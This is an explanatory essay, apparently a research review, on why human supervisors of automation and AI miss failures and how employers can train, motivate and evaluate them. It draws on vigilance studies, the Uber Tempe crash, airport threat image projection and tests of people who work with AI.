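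For doctors, the equivalent is to do some cases with the AI off, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. The harm to patients depends on how much the AI helps. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* analysed about 17,600 colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without. At that difference, a clinic that turned the AI off for one in five patients would miss adenomas in about four more patients per 1,000. If the AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, as in the meta-analysis, the clinic would miss them in about 16 more per 1,000.

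Most of these would be small growths. Neither the same analysis nor a randomised trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a significant difference in advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection* (2026), reports that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI. The Japanese study did not randomise patients, so differences between the groups may explain this result, but it still makes it harder to assume that a patient examined without AI gets worse care.

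How much practice people need is largely unknown. The 1971 experiment showed that four months without flying is too long for mental skills. American rules let pilots go almost two years without flying before they lose the right to fly by sight without passengers, but only six months before they lose the right to fly on instruments. These limits are for pilots who have stopped flying, so they are weak evidence about someone who watches an autopilot every day. In the Polish clinics, doctors worked without AI almost half the time. If the drop there was a real effect of AI, even that much unaided work did not prevent it.

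No published trial seems to have compared practice schedules. An employer could run one by randomly assigning staff to unaided practice every one, three or six months, then testing all of them without the machine after a year. The test should include an unfamiliar fault to diagnose, because the 747 pilots would have looked competent if they had been tested only on hand flying.

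## What motivates people to keep monitoring?

A supervisor with the skills to catch a fault will still miss it if they aren't looking. Wiener and Curry wanted operators to be motivated to monitor as well as trained for it. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that telling people to pay attention works only for a while.

### The limits of willpower

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. Norman Mackworth, a Cambridge psychologist, had people watch a pointer that jumped round a blank clock face once a second. They had to press a key whenever it made an occasional double jump. In two-hour sessions, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later half hour. This fall in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on effective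 watching from Mackworth's work.

Mackworth also tried encouragement. When people were telephoned in the middle of the session and asked to do even better, their detection improved again, but the effect wore off within the next hour.

Psychologists still disagree about why detection falls. One view is that people get bored when nothing happens, so their thoughts drift to something more interesting. The 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator fit this view, since their minds wandered more on autopilot than when they flew by hand. The other view is that watching for something rare is hard work that uses up mental capacity faster than it recovers. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued this in 2008, noting that people rate such tasks as demanding and stressful, which is odd if the tasks simply give them too little to do. But boredom can be stressful too, and making yourself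 pay attention to something dull takes effort, so these ratings don't show which view is right.

Part of the fall may come from caution rather than failing attention. People who learn that signals are rare become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, so they miss more real signals but raise fewer false alarms.

The dispute matters because operators need more to do if they are bored and less if they are exhausted. Shorter spells on watch should help in either case, and Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their detection rate. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect that telling operators to concentrate will have a lasting effect.

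Telling people to check is not much more effective. In the experiment that compared crews of one and two, Skitka told some students that they could verify the automated aid's prompts and others that they must. The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong prompts and the second followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the students who had learned about automation bias did clearly better, following an average of 2.59.

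### Having to answer for the result

People may try harder if they expect to have to explain themselves to somebody, which psychologists call accountability. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this on students in 2000, in another experiment with an imperfect automated aid. Some students expected to have to justify their performance afterwards, and the researchers varied what they would have to justify. Students accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for fast responses or for tracking the target did not reduce these errors.

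The result is plausible because a student who expects questions about tracking has a reason to watch the target and neglect the gauges. It should worry employers who judge supervisors mainly by how many cases they clear per hour.

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only one other published experiment on accountability in people supervising automation. In that experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable.

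Wilkins's count leaves out a less encouraging test with airline pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots in a simulator with a modern automated cockpit and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. A later look at the data showed that pilots who said they *felt* accountable made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes these pilots as checking the automation more. Careful pilots may well both feel accountable and check more, so the pattern does not show that instilling the feeling would improve anyone's checking. Professional pilots may also already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them, which would explain why the manipulation worked only on students.

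In most of this research, an experimenter was in the room. To remove that influence, Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with a software partner. Half of them expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared with the partner and in both players' scores, but there was no detectable difference in their workload or in how ready they felt to justify their decisions. Nobody knows how long such effects last, and an operator who answers to a manager for years may get used to being accountable.

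Accountability can also push people toward the wrong decision. It seems to work best when people learn, before they decide, that they will have to explain themselves, and when they cannot tell what their audience wants to hear. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that trying to anticipate a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. For example, if a hospital's managers are proud of their new diagnostic software, a doctor who must always justify disagreeing with it, but never has to justify agreeing, has a good reason to agree.

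### Pay and feedback

Financial incentives have mixed results. In 2016, Michael Esterman and colleagues reported on people who did a ten-minute attention task and could keep up to $18. In one version, each error cost them a little money, and performance fell over time as usual. In the other, they lost the whole sum if they got a single target near the end wrong, and performance fell less. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the exhaustion theory, since the prospect of a loss should not restore mental resources that have run out. But ten minutes is a very short watch, and these people knew that the decisive moment was coming, while a supervisor of a reliable machine may wait years for one.

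Paying people for each error they catch is a flawed incentive when errors are rare. Suppose a check takes ten seconds, one output in 1,000 is wrong, and the employer pays $5 for every error found. A reviewer who checks everything would take about 2.8 hours to earn $5, and could earn it faster by reporting doubtful outputs as errors, unless false reports were penalized. Payment can also stop people from using automation that would help, as it seems to have done with Montgomery's students, who earned points only for the gauge events they caught themselves.

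Feedback looks more promising. When Mackworth told people after each signal whether they had caught or missed it, their detection hardly declined. But giving feedback requires knowing the right answer, and a control room often has an operator because nobody else knows it. Regular feedback there depends on later outcomes or on test failures that the employer has planted.

### A second person

Another common remedy is to add a second person. If two people each miss 30% of faults and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss a given fault only 9% of the time.

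Skitka's two-person crews got no such benefit. The experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped to monitor and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for catching events. Across all the crews, people missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to report.

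One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort as a member of a group. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment on detecting brief flashes on a screen, in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. The co-pilot's arithmetic is another possible explanation, because it is hard to monitor well while multiplying. An employer who adds a second person should probably give that person something specific to watch and no competing work. On Flight 401, none of the three flight crew members had the job of watching the altitude.

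### Do tired operators check less?

Manzey's group in Berlin tested whether tired people save effort by leaving more to the machine. Thirty-two engineering students used AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system. Each student worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which was at night for half of the students and during the day for the others.

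| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | 92% | 97% |
| Time from the alarm to ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The tired students checked more and caught the aid's error far more often. With 16 people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, but a gap this wide would seldom arise by chance. The researchers think that people who knew they were sleepy took extra care to compensate, and that staying busy may have helped them stay awake.

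The students took extra care at night, but they found the work more effortful and became slower at a side task. Those whose aid normally carried out the repairs also had more trouble at night when they had to go back to diagnosing faults without it.

The experiment shows that carelessness with automation can't be put down simply to tiredness, because the rested students were the careless ones. But it doesn't make a case for night shifts. The students had six faults to deal with in every 40 minutes, had been explicitly warned to check the aid, and had to stay up for only one night. Someone watching an empty road at 4 a.m. has much less to keep them awake.

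### Making the job worth doing

If willpower runs out and outside pressure has uneven effects, the remaining option is to change the job. Wiener and Curry advised designers to give underloaded operators meaningful duties that bear on the main task. The duties should bear on the main task because extra work can easily crowd out monitoring, as the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues showed. A useful duty requires a person to look at the readings that would reveal a fault. One example is predicting the fuel remaining at the next waypoint and comparing the prediction with the gauge.

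Few researchers have followed overseers in a real job for long. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors had to review an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each week they read at least five of its conversations and commented on how it should have behaved.

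The tutors disliked the task, even though the workload was manageable and they had plenty of freedom. It lacked stimulation because the conversations were much alike. It gave them little sense of mastery because they couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. It also lacked relatedness, or contact with other people, which was what many of them valued in tutoring. One tutor called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors brought it up less and less in the weekly staff meetings.

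In week 9 the researchers changed the software in six ways.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Seven of the eight tutors valued it, but still found the work repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community, and some tutors then wanted contact with students too |
| Comments on the tutors' own reviews | Tutors wanted them more often and sooner |
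| Messages to students | Some tutors used them to correct specific problems, but students could not reply |
| Saving a conversation for later | Few needed it, though one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| New instructions for the AI, drawn from the tutors' comments | The purpose of the work became clearer, but doubts about its effect remained |

Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors. Ratings of relatedness stayed the same or fell for all but one, perhaps because having a little contact made the tutors notice how much contact they lacked.

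An interface could not have fixed some of the tutors' problems. They doubted that their comments influenced the AI, and they were largely right, since the lecturer had let those comments change it only once. They also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, about what a good answer looked like. Faas and colleagues argue that better software could expose these disagreements but not resolve them, since someone in charge has to decide how the AI should behave.

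The study had no comparison group, the tutors used the new software for only about three weeks, and nobody measured whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes. It is therefore evidence only about how oversight feels to the people who do it. It is reasonable to guess that they would also do it worse, and the same probably applies to people who approve an AI agent's actions one after another.

Oversight can be rewarding. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, human tutors supervised an AI tutor during its sessions with pupils, and three of them said in interviews that the work had helped them develop professionally. Unlike the statistics tutors, they could see a pupil respond to what they had approved. But they approved the vast majority of what the AI wrote, and Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn the job from the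 AI may come to share its judgement, which would make them less able to notice when it is wrong.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was driving a test route in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat had finished a three-week training course and completed the route 73 times with the system in control. Their job was to watch the road, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over if necessary.

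The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it never predicted her path. It could not anticipate pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to act.

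The operator was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. Their eyes had been off the road for nearly a third of the trip. They looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or at least slow down.

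Uber prohibited operators from using phones at the wheel and could dismiss them for doing so. A camera also recorded the operator, but managers looked at the recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and didn't record how often they did so. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 operators using phones, of whom they dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever looked at a recording of the operator involved in the Tempe crash.

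That operator had received an award for performance in the last quarter of 2017. The criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so an operator could apparently win it without anyone checking whether they watched the road. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one, which the NTSB thought had made the weak oversight worse. Skitka's results with pairs of students suggest that a second person doesn't guarantee better monitoring, but a colleague in the car would make it harder for an operator to watch television for half an hour.

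### Who is to blame when a monitor fails?

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by a phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that this ranking blames the operator even though the NTSB's own analysis shows how much had gone wrong beforehand. The NTSB's chairman seemed to agree in part. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes him as calling the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

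The general objection is that companies give people a job that people are known to do badly, then blame them for doing it badly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Blaming the monitor also lets the company leave the design and staffing unchanged. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) raises a similar worry about hospitals counting on doctors' watchfulness to make AI safe. In the Tempe case, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

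However, the vigilance decrement explains why a person's attention drifts, not why the operator started a television show. The operator broke a rule they knew and could have followed. Excusing monitors altogether also has a drawback. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems can weaken their users' sense of moral responsibility, and the experiments with students suggest that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result.

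This reply refutes the claim that the operator bore no responsibility, but it does not reduce Uber's, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them. Wiener describes defences against error as a series of imperfect filters. Uber had removed one by switching off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking on and no action by the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and left the Volvo system on.

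A fair way to judge a failure is to ask whether most trained operators, with the same hours and supervision, would also have missed the hazard. If so, punishing the one who did will not protect anybody. Most of Uber's operators were presumably not watching television, so this one deserved some blame. But a few scattered checks had already caught 18 others using their phones, so Uber's managers had good reason to think the problem was common.

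Severe punishment can also hide the problem from the people who could fix it. Uber encouraged its operators to report their own and their colleagues' violations, but treated phone use as grounds for dismissal. An operator who caught themselves reaching for their phone on a dull stretch of road would have had little reason to report it.

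## How should a supervisor's monitoring be evaluated?

A few months before the Tempe crash, Uber gave the operator a performance award whose criteria did not include watching the road. A clean safety record would also have been a poor test of the operator's monitoring, because an operator can go a long time without being needed. Suppose a machine makes one error in 10,000 outputs and its supervisor handles 2,000 outputs a year. An error will occur about once every five years, so a supervisor who never checks anything has an 82% chance of missing no errors in a given year. The record also stays clean if the supervisor misses an error and nobody finds out.

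Wiener and Curry wanted employers to evaluate monitoring but did not explain how. An obvious way is to create failures for supervisors to catch, and airports have done this for years.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

At many airports, software adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. This is called threat image projection. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the screen immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, they inspect the bag again without the fake image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who catch too few fakes, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

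Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They tested how much the scores depended on luck, since some screeners get easier images than others. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and measured how well the halves agreed. From this they calculated the scores' reliability, the share of variation between screeners that reflects real differences in performance. Textbooks recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for rough comparisons, and at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person.

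| Reliability | Images needed per screener, first half-year | Images needed per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The average screener saw 345 planted images in six months. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few planted images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. If the airport had used those scores to send the lowest scorers for retraining, it would have picked some whose low scores were due to chance.

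More images were needed by the end because the average score had risen above 90%. When nearly everyone is close to the maximum, the remaining differences are mostly chance. Scores may have risen because the screeners improved or because they came to recognise the fakes. The airport's two image libraries each held about 250 items seen from four angles, so a screener who worked there for all four years at the average rate would have seen each item roughly five times.

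*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that easy images make poor tests. Cabin-baggage screeners detected nearly all the fake threats they were shown, and the correlation between their scores on odd and even days was only 0.33 over seven months. Screeners of checked baggage had harder images, and their correlation was 0.70 after one month. The images also differed in more than difficulty, because the checked-baggage system showed complete, prepared bags, whereas the cabin system put fake items at random places in images of passengers' own bags.

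A reliable score could still measure only skill at spotting planted images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners found the item 79% of the time. The odds of finding it were nearly 1.5 times as high for a screener who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images, which would raise 79% to about 85%.

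Screeners' scores on planted images modestly predict how well they detect real weapons. The scores also overstate that ability, since screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items.

### What 18 out of 20 means

Few employers can plant hundreds of failures for each supervisor. If an employer plants 20 and the supervisor catches 18, the score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The supervisor might therefore miss anywhere from about 3% to 30% of failures.

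| Planted failures caught | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |

A pass mark of 18 out of 20 would fail about a third of supervisors whose true rate is 90% and pass about a fifth of those whose true rate is 80%.

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence of good monitoring. A supervisor who misses 10% of failures has a 12% chance of catching 20 in a row. The test must include 29 failures to bring that chance below 5%, or 59 if the supervisor misses only 5% of failures.

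These figures are also valid only if the planted failures resemble the ones that matter. The Berlin trainees who had learned to notice faults that the alarm missed still followed wrong diagnoses, so a test needs several failures of each kind, which means fewer of each than if it covered only one kind. One solution is to pool the team's results. If 30 supervisors each face 20 failures, the 600 results are probably enough to see whether the team tends to overlook one kind of failure, but 20 results per person are too few to rank its members.

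### Why false alarms count

Two screeners with the same score on planted weapons could differ greatly in how often they flag other bags. A screener who flagged every bag would catch every planted weapon. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, cabin screeners' alarm rates on bags without a planted image ranged from 0% to 19%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions of this kind, separates how well people tell threats from harmless objects (their sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before they act (their criterion). Let *H* be the share of threats that someone flags and *F* the share of harmless bags. The function *z* turns each share into a distance on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64. Then

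sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A low or negative criterion means that the person intervenes readily. Here are two imaginary screeners:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Threats flagged | 90% | 80% |
| Harmless bags flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 2.12 | 2.49 |
| Criterion | −0.22 | 0.40 |

Ana catches more weapons than Ben, but Ben is better at telling weapons from harmless objects. If he flagged harmless bags as often as Ana does, he would catch about 95% of the threats. An airport that looked only at the weapons caught would train Ben to recognize weapons. That training would be more useful to Ana, since Ben only needs to flag doubtful bags more readily.

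Most cabin-baggage systems can't provide these numbers. An alarm on a bag without a planted image may be correct, and screeners also reject many bags for ordinary violations such as a large bottle of water, so Buser and colleagues had no usable false-alarm figures. In the checked-baggage study, half of the test images were bags known to be harmless, so any alarm on those bags was known to be false. Employers in other fields can do the same by including cases where the machine's output looks odd but is correct, and counting how often supervisors wrongly change it.

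How readily someone ought to intervene depends on the stakes and on how common errors are. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula for the best threshold. In a simplified form, it is

threshold = (share of outputs that are right / share that are wrong) × (harm of a needless intervention / harm of a missed error).

Suppose one output in 100 is wrong, and missing an error is 50 times as bad as intervening needlessly. The threshold is 99 × 1/50, or about 2. The supervisor should intervene when what they see is at least twice as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one.

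### Tests that change the behaviour they measure

If an examiner plants errors in 20 of every 100 outputs to get enough failures to count, the threshold falls to 4 × 1/50, or 0.08. A sensible supervisor who notices this will step in on evidence about 25 times weaker than they would need at work, so the test measures how well they do when they expect frequent failures.

People also miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare. Airports plant images of fake threats partly to counteract this, by giving screeners more to find and telling them how they did. The planted images therefore improve the performance they are used to measure. This doesn't distort the measurement at an airport that plants them all year, because screeners are tested under their normal working conditions. But it is a serious problem for a company that tests its supervisors for only one week a year, because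 the results will overstate how well they monitor during the rest of the year, when the machine almost never fails.

Keeping planted failures rare avoids most of this distortion, but makes the evaluation slow. A supervisor who reviews 40 cases a day, one in 100 of them planted, needs 250 working days to encounter 100 planted failures.

Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only planted images of threats, never real ones, may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted image. They advise airports to continue covert tests, which keep screeners expecting real threats and also test hand searches.

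Planted failures have to be harmless too. An airport can remove a fake gun from the screen at once, but a hospital can't let a doctor treat a patient based on a planted diagnosis. It would have to use old cases, or make sure someone corrects the error before anyone acts on it. Airlines rehearse failures in simulators for the same reason.

### Recording what people check

An employer can evaluate monitoring without waiting for failures by recording which readings people open while the machine is right, as researchers did in the AutoCAMS experiments. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, a student who received 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one provided 20 measurements of checking but only one test of whether they would catch an error.

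Such records show what someone opened but not whether they took it in. Nearly half of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis would have had perfect checking scores.

Eye tracking applies the same idea to displays that are always visible. Operators who miss an automated system's errors tend to have looked less at the raw data, so a supervisor who rarely looks at them is probably not monitoring well. But normal eye movements, like clicks, do not prove understanding. How long a supervisor looks may be more informative, as it was in the Berlin experiments.

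It would be better to combine these click records with questions about what the readings showed, which an employer could ask after a few randomly chosen cases each month. If the employer scores only the clicks, people have a reason to click on everything.

### How much checking is enough?

A supervisor's record of checking should be compared with a standard, but checking everything is often the wrong one. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that complacency researchers could not call an operator complacent just for missing a failure or checking rarely. The researchers had to show that the operator checked less often than was best, given how often the machine failed and what else needed attention. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their complaint that the word "complacency" serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the design of the system may be at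 fault.

How often a supervisor should check automation depends on how often it fails, how long each check takes and how much harm a missed failure does. Suppose the automation fails once in 200 cases and each check takes one minute. Checking every case then takes 200 minutes for each failure found, so it is worthwhile only if a missed failure does more harm than losing 200 minutes of work. A supervisor who never checks is making the right choice if a missed failure takes half an hour to correct, but one who checks 95% of cases is checking too little if a missed failure could destroy a plant.

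In general, a check is worthwhile when *pdL* > *k*, where *p* is the chance of a failure, *d* the chance that the check reveals it, *L* the time lost if it is missed and *k* the time the check takes. If checks reveal only 80% of failures, the break-even value of *L* in the example rises from 200 minutes to 250.

An average rate can also hide which cases need attention. Suppose five of 1,000 cases are failures, four of those five are among 100 difficult cases, and each missed failure wastes 500 minutes. Checks are perfect and still take a minute each.

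| What the supervisor checks | Minutes spent | Minutes of loss avoided | Net benefit in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Only the difficult cases | 100 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| 100 cases at random (average) | 100 | 250 | 150 |

The supervisor who checks only the difficult cases does best, although a manager who looked at their overall checking rate of 10% might suspect complacency. Another supervisor who also checks 10% of cases is wasting most of those checks.

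This benchmark is hard to apply because operators rarely know how often a machine fails. After 200 correct outputs in a row, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a one-minute check saves time on average if missing a failure would lose more than 67 minutes. New systems therefore need more checking than their record so far seems to justify.

Researchers have tried to apply such a benchmark to experiments. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model of how people should divide their attention in a flight simulation where one task is automated. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This could happen if checking takes so little time or effort that it is worthwhile at every level of reliability tested. When the researchers applied the model to earlier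 data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than others. Infrequent checking can therefore still be a fault under Moray and Inagaki's objection, but evaluators have to work out what good checking would have been before they can judge it.

If a supervisor checks too little, the remedy depends on the reason. Aerossurance describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a human factors consultant, to stop talking about complacency and ask whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. In one of its examples, railway workers near Doncaster walked back from a job in 2015 while trains were still running. Nothing happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch, and they had a near miss. An employer could ask supervisors how often they think the machine fails and how much harm a missed failure would do. Supervisors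 who answer wrongly need better information, while those who answer correctly but still don't check may be taking a risk that the employer would not accept, or may have too little time.

### The pilot who monitors

Airlines have made monitoring a job with visible steps. One pilot flies and the other is the "pilot monitoring", a title that replaced "pilot not flying". American regulations require the monitoring pilot to carry out the monitoring duties set out in the airline's manuals. Under FAA guidance from 2017, those duties include tracking the aircraft's path and systems, calling out deviations and intervening if necessary.

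Many of the calls have set wording and timing. The monitoring pilot typically announces when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, and speaks up during an approach if the speed or rate of descent goes outside set limits. Airlines also set a height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather, below which the crew should abandon an unstable approach. Many airlines teach pilots to take control if the other pilot does not respond to two challenges.

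These rules make monitoring easier to evaluate, because an examiner in a simulator can hear whether a call came and how late it was. Instead of planting a failure in the automation, the examiner can ask the flying pilot to make a deliberate mistake, such as descending through an assigned altitude, and wait for the other pilot to react.

Routine calls are weaker evidence of monitoring than calls about deviations, because a pilot can say "one thousand to go" out of habit but has to notice a falling airspeed to mention it. Even so, Casner and colleagues' 747 pilots often mentioned a failed instrument and did nothing more about it. An examiner who ticked a box for each remark would have given them almost full marks. It makes more sense to score separately whether the pilot noticed the problem, said so, worked out what it meant and made sure that someone corrected it.

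Pilots know when they are in a simulator with an examiner, so a good result shows what they can do rather than what they usually do. Airlines also need observations from ordinary flights, although an observer in the cockpit may make a crew more careful too.

### Testing people who work with AI

When the machine is an AI that can answer almost any question, a test can easily measure the AI's ability instead of the supervisor's. A candidate who pastes the whole task into a chatbot and submits its reply may do as well as someone who checked the reply carefully. Peh and colleagues therefore argue that examiners should give each task to the AI alone before using it to test people.

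They call the AI's success rate on its own the AI floor. Strictly, it is the success rate of the best strategy that takes no skill, such as pasting in the task piece by piece. If the floor is *c* and a person has the skill to do the human part of a task with probability *F*, they pass with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*)*F*.

With a floor of 50%, someone who can do the human part of only 40% of tasks will pass 70%. The examiner would need about three times as many tasks to measure people's ability as precisely as with no floor.

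Many familiar ways of making a task harder do not stop an AI from passing it. Peh and colleagues ran about 700 simulations with a current commercial model in October 2026. When the model received a faulty draft along with the source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. In all ten runs of another test, it noticed two conflicting figures in the materials. An employer who lets supervisors use the AI when testing whether they can find such errors could learn very little about the supervisors.

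The test that Peh and colleagues are developing uses several defences. Some tasks introduce new information partway through. In others, software inserts errors into the AI's finished draft. The researchers had first told the AI to include a falsehood, but it refused, and sometimes revealed the plan by explaining why. To pass, candidates have to correct the errors and leave alone statements that are surprising but true.

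After candidates submit their work, the examiner switches off the AI and asks them about what they submitted. They get credit for describing it correctly, even if it was wrong, because the marks for the work already reflect the mistake. This separates candidates who misjudged something in their work from those who never read it. The precedent is a study in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

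The test does not reward speed, because sending the AI's answer unread is always fastest. It also supplies every fact a task requires, so knowledge of a particular job gives no advantage. That is reasonable for comparing applicants from different professions. But a hospital that wants to know whether a radiologist can supervise its software should use a test that requires medical knowledge, because the radiologist would use that knowledge to catch errors.

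The evidence for this design comes entirely from simulated candidates, and the researchers work for the institute that is developing the test commercially. Of 155 simulated candidates who copied the AI's answer, one reached the passing standard. The routine screening runs the AI only five times on each task, and even if the AI fails all five, its true success rate could be as high as 45%. In the simulations, a single careless slip made a candidate fail the whole test when each skill had one task, but the candidate could still pass when each skill had two shorter tasks.

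An employer who adopts a new model has to repeat the screening, because the new model may no longer make the mistakes that people had to catch in the old one's work. A task that used to test the supervisor may then measure only the AI's performance.

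## Do prompts and cues at the moment of decision work better than training?

Employers can control when supervisors see the machine's advice, what appears beside it and what they must do before accepting it. Unlike training and evaluation, which aim to change the supervisor, these measures apply at the moment of decision, so nobody has to remember a lesson from months ago. But a prompt takes time at every decision, including those where the machine is right.

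### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is any procedure that makes people form their own judgement before they see or accept the machine's. Doctors used versions of it before AI, such as checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people form a general impression of how good the AI is and act on that, and rarely think through each recommendation.

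The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained the replacements it suggested. In two conditions, participants saw its advice immediately, and in one of these they also saw a note when the AI was unsure. In three forcing conditions, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it, depending on the condition.

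| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | No advice | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it undid only about half of the harm that advice caused. People with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong.

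It also produced no clear overall gain. Catching more of the AI's errors should have raised the score across all meals by nearly 5 points, but the score rose by only 1, so people may also have rejected more of the AI's correct advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found this trade-off when an AI's advice was delayed and shown only selectively. People relied less on the AI's errors, but they also disregarded its correct advice more often.

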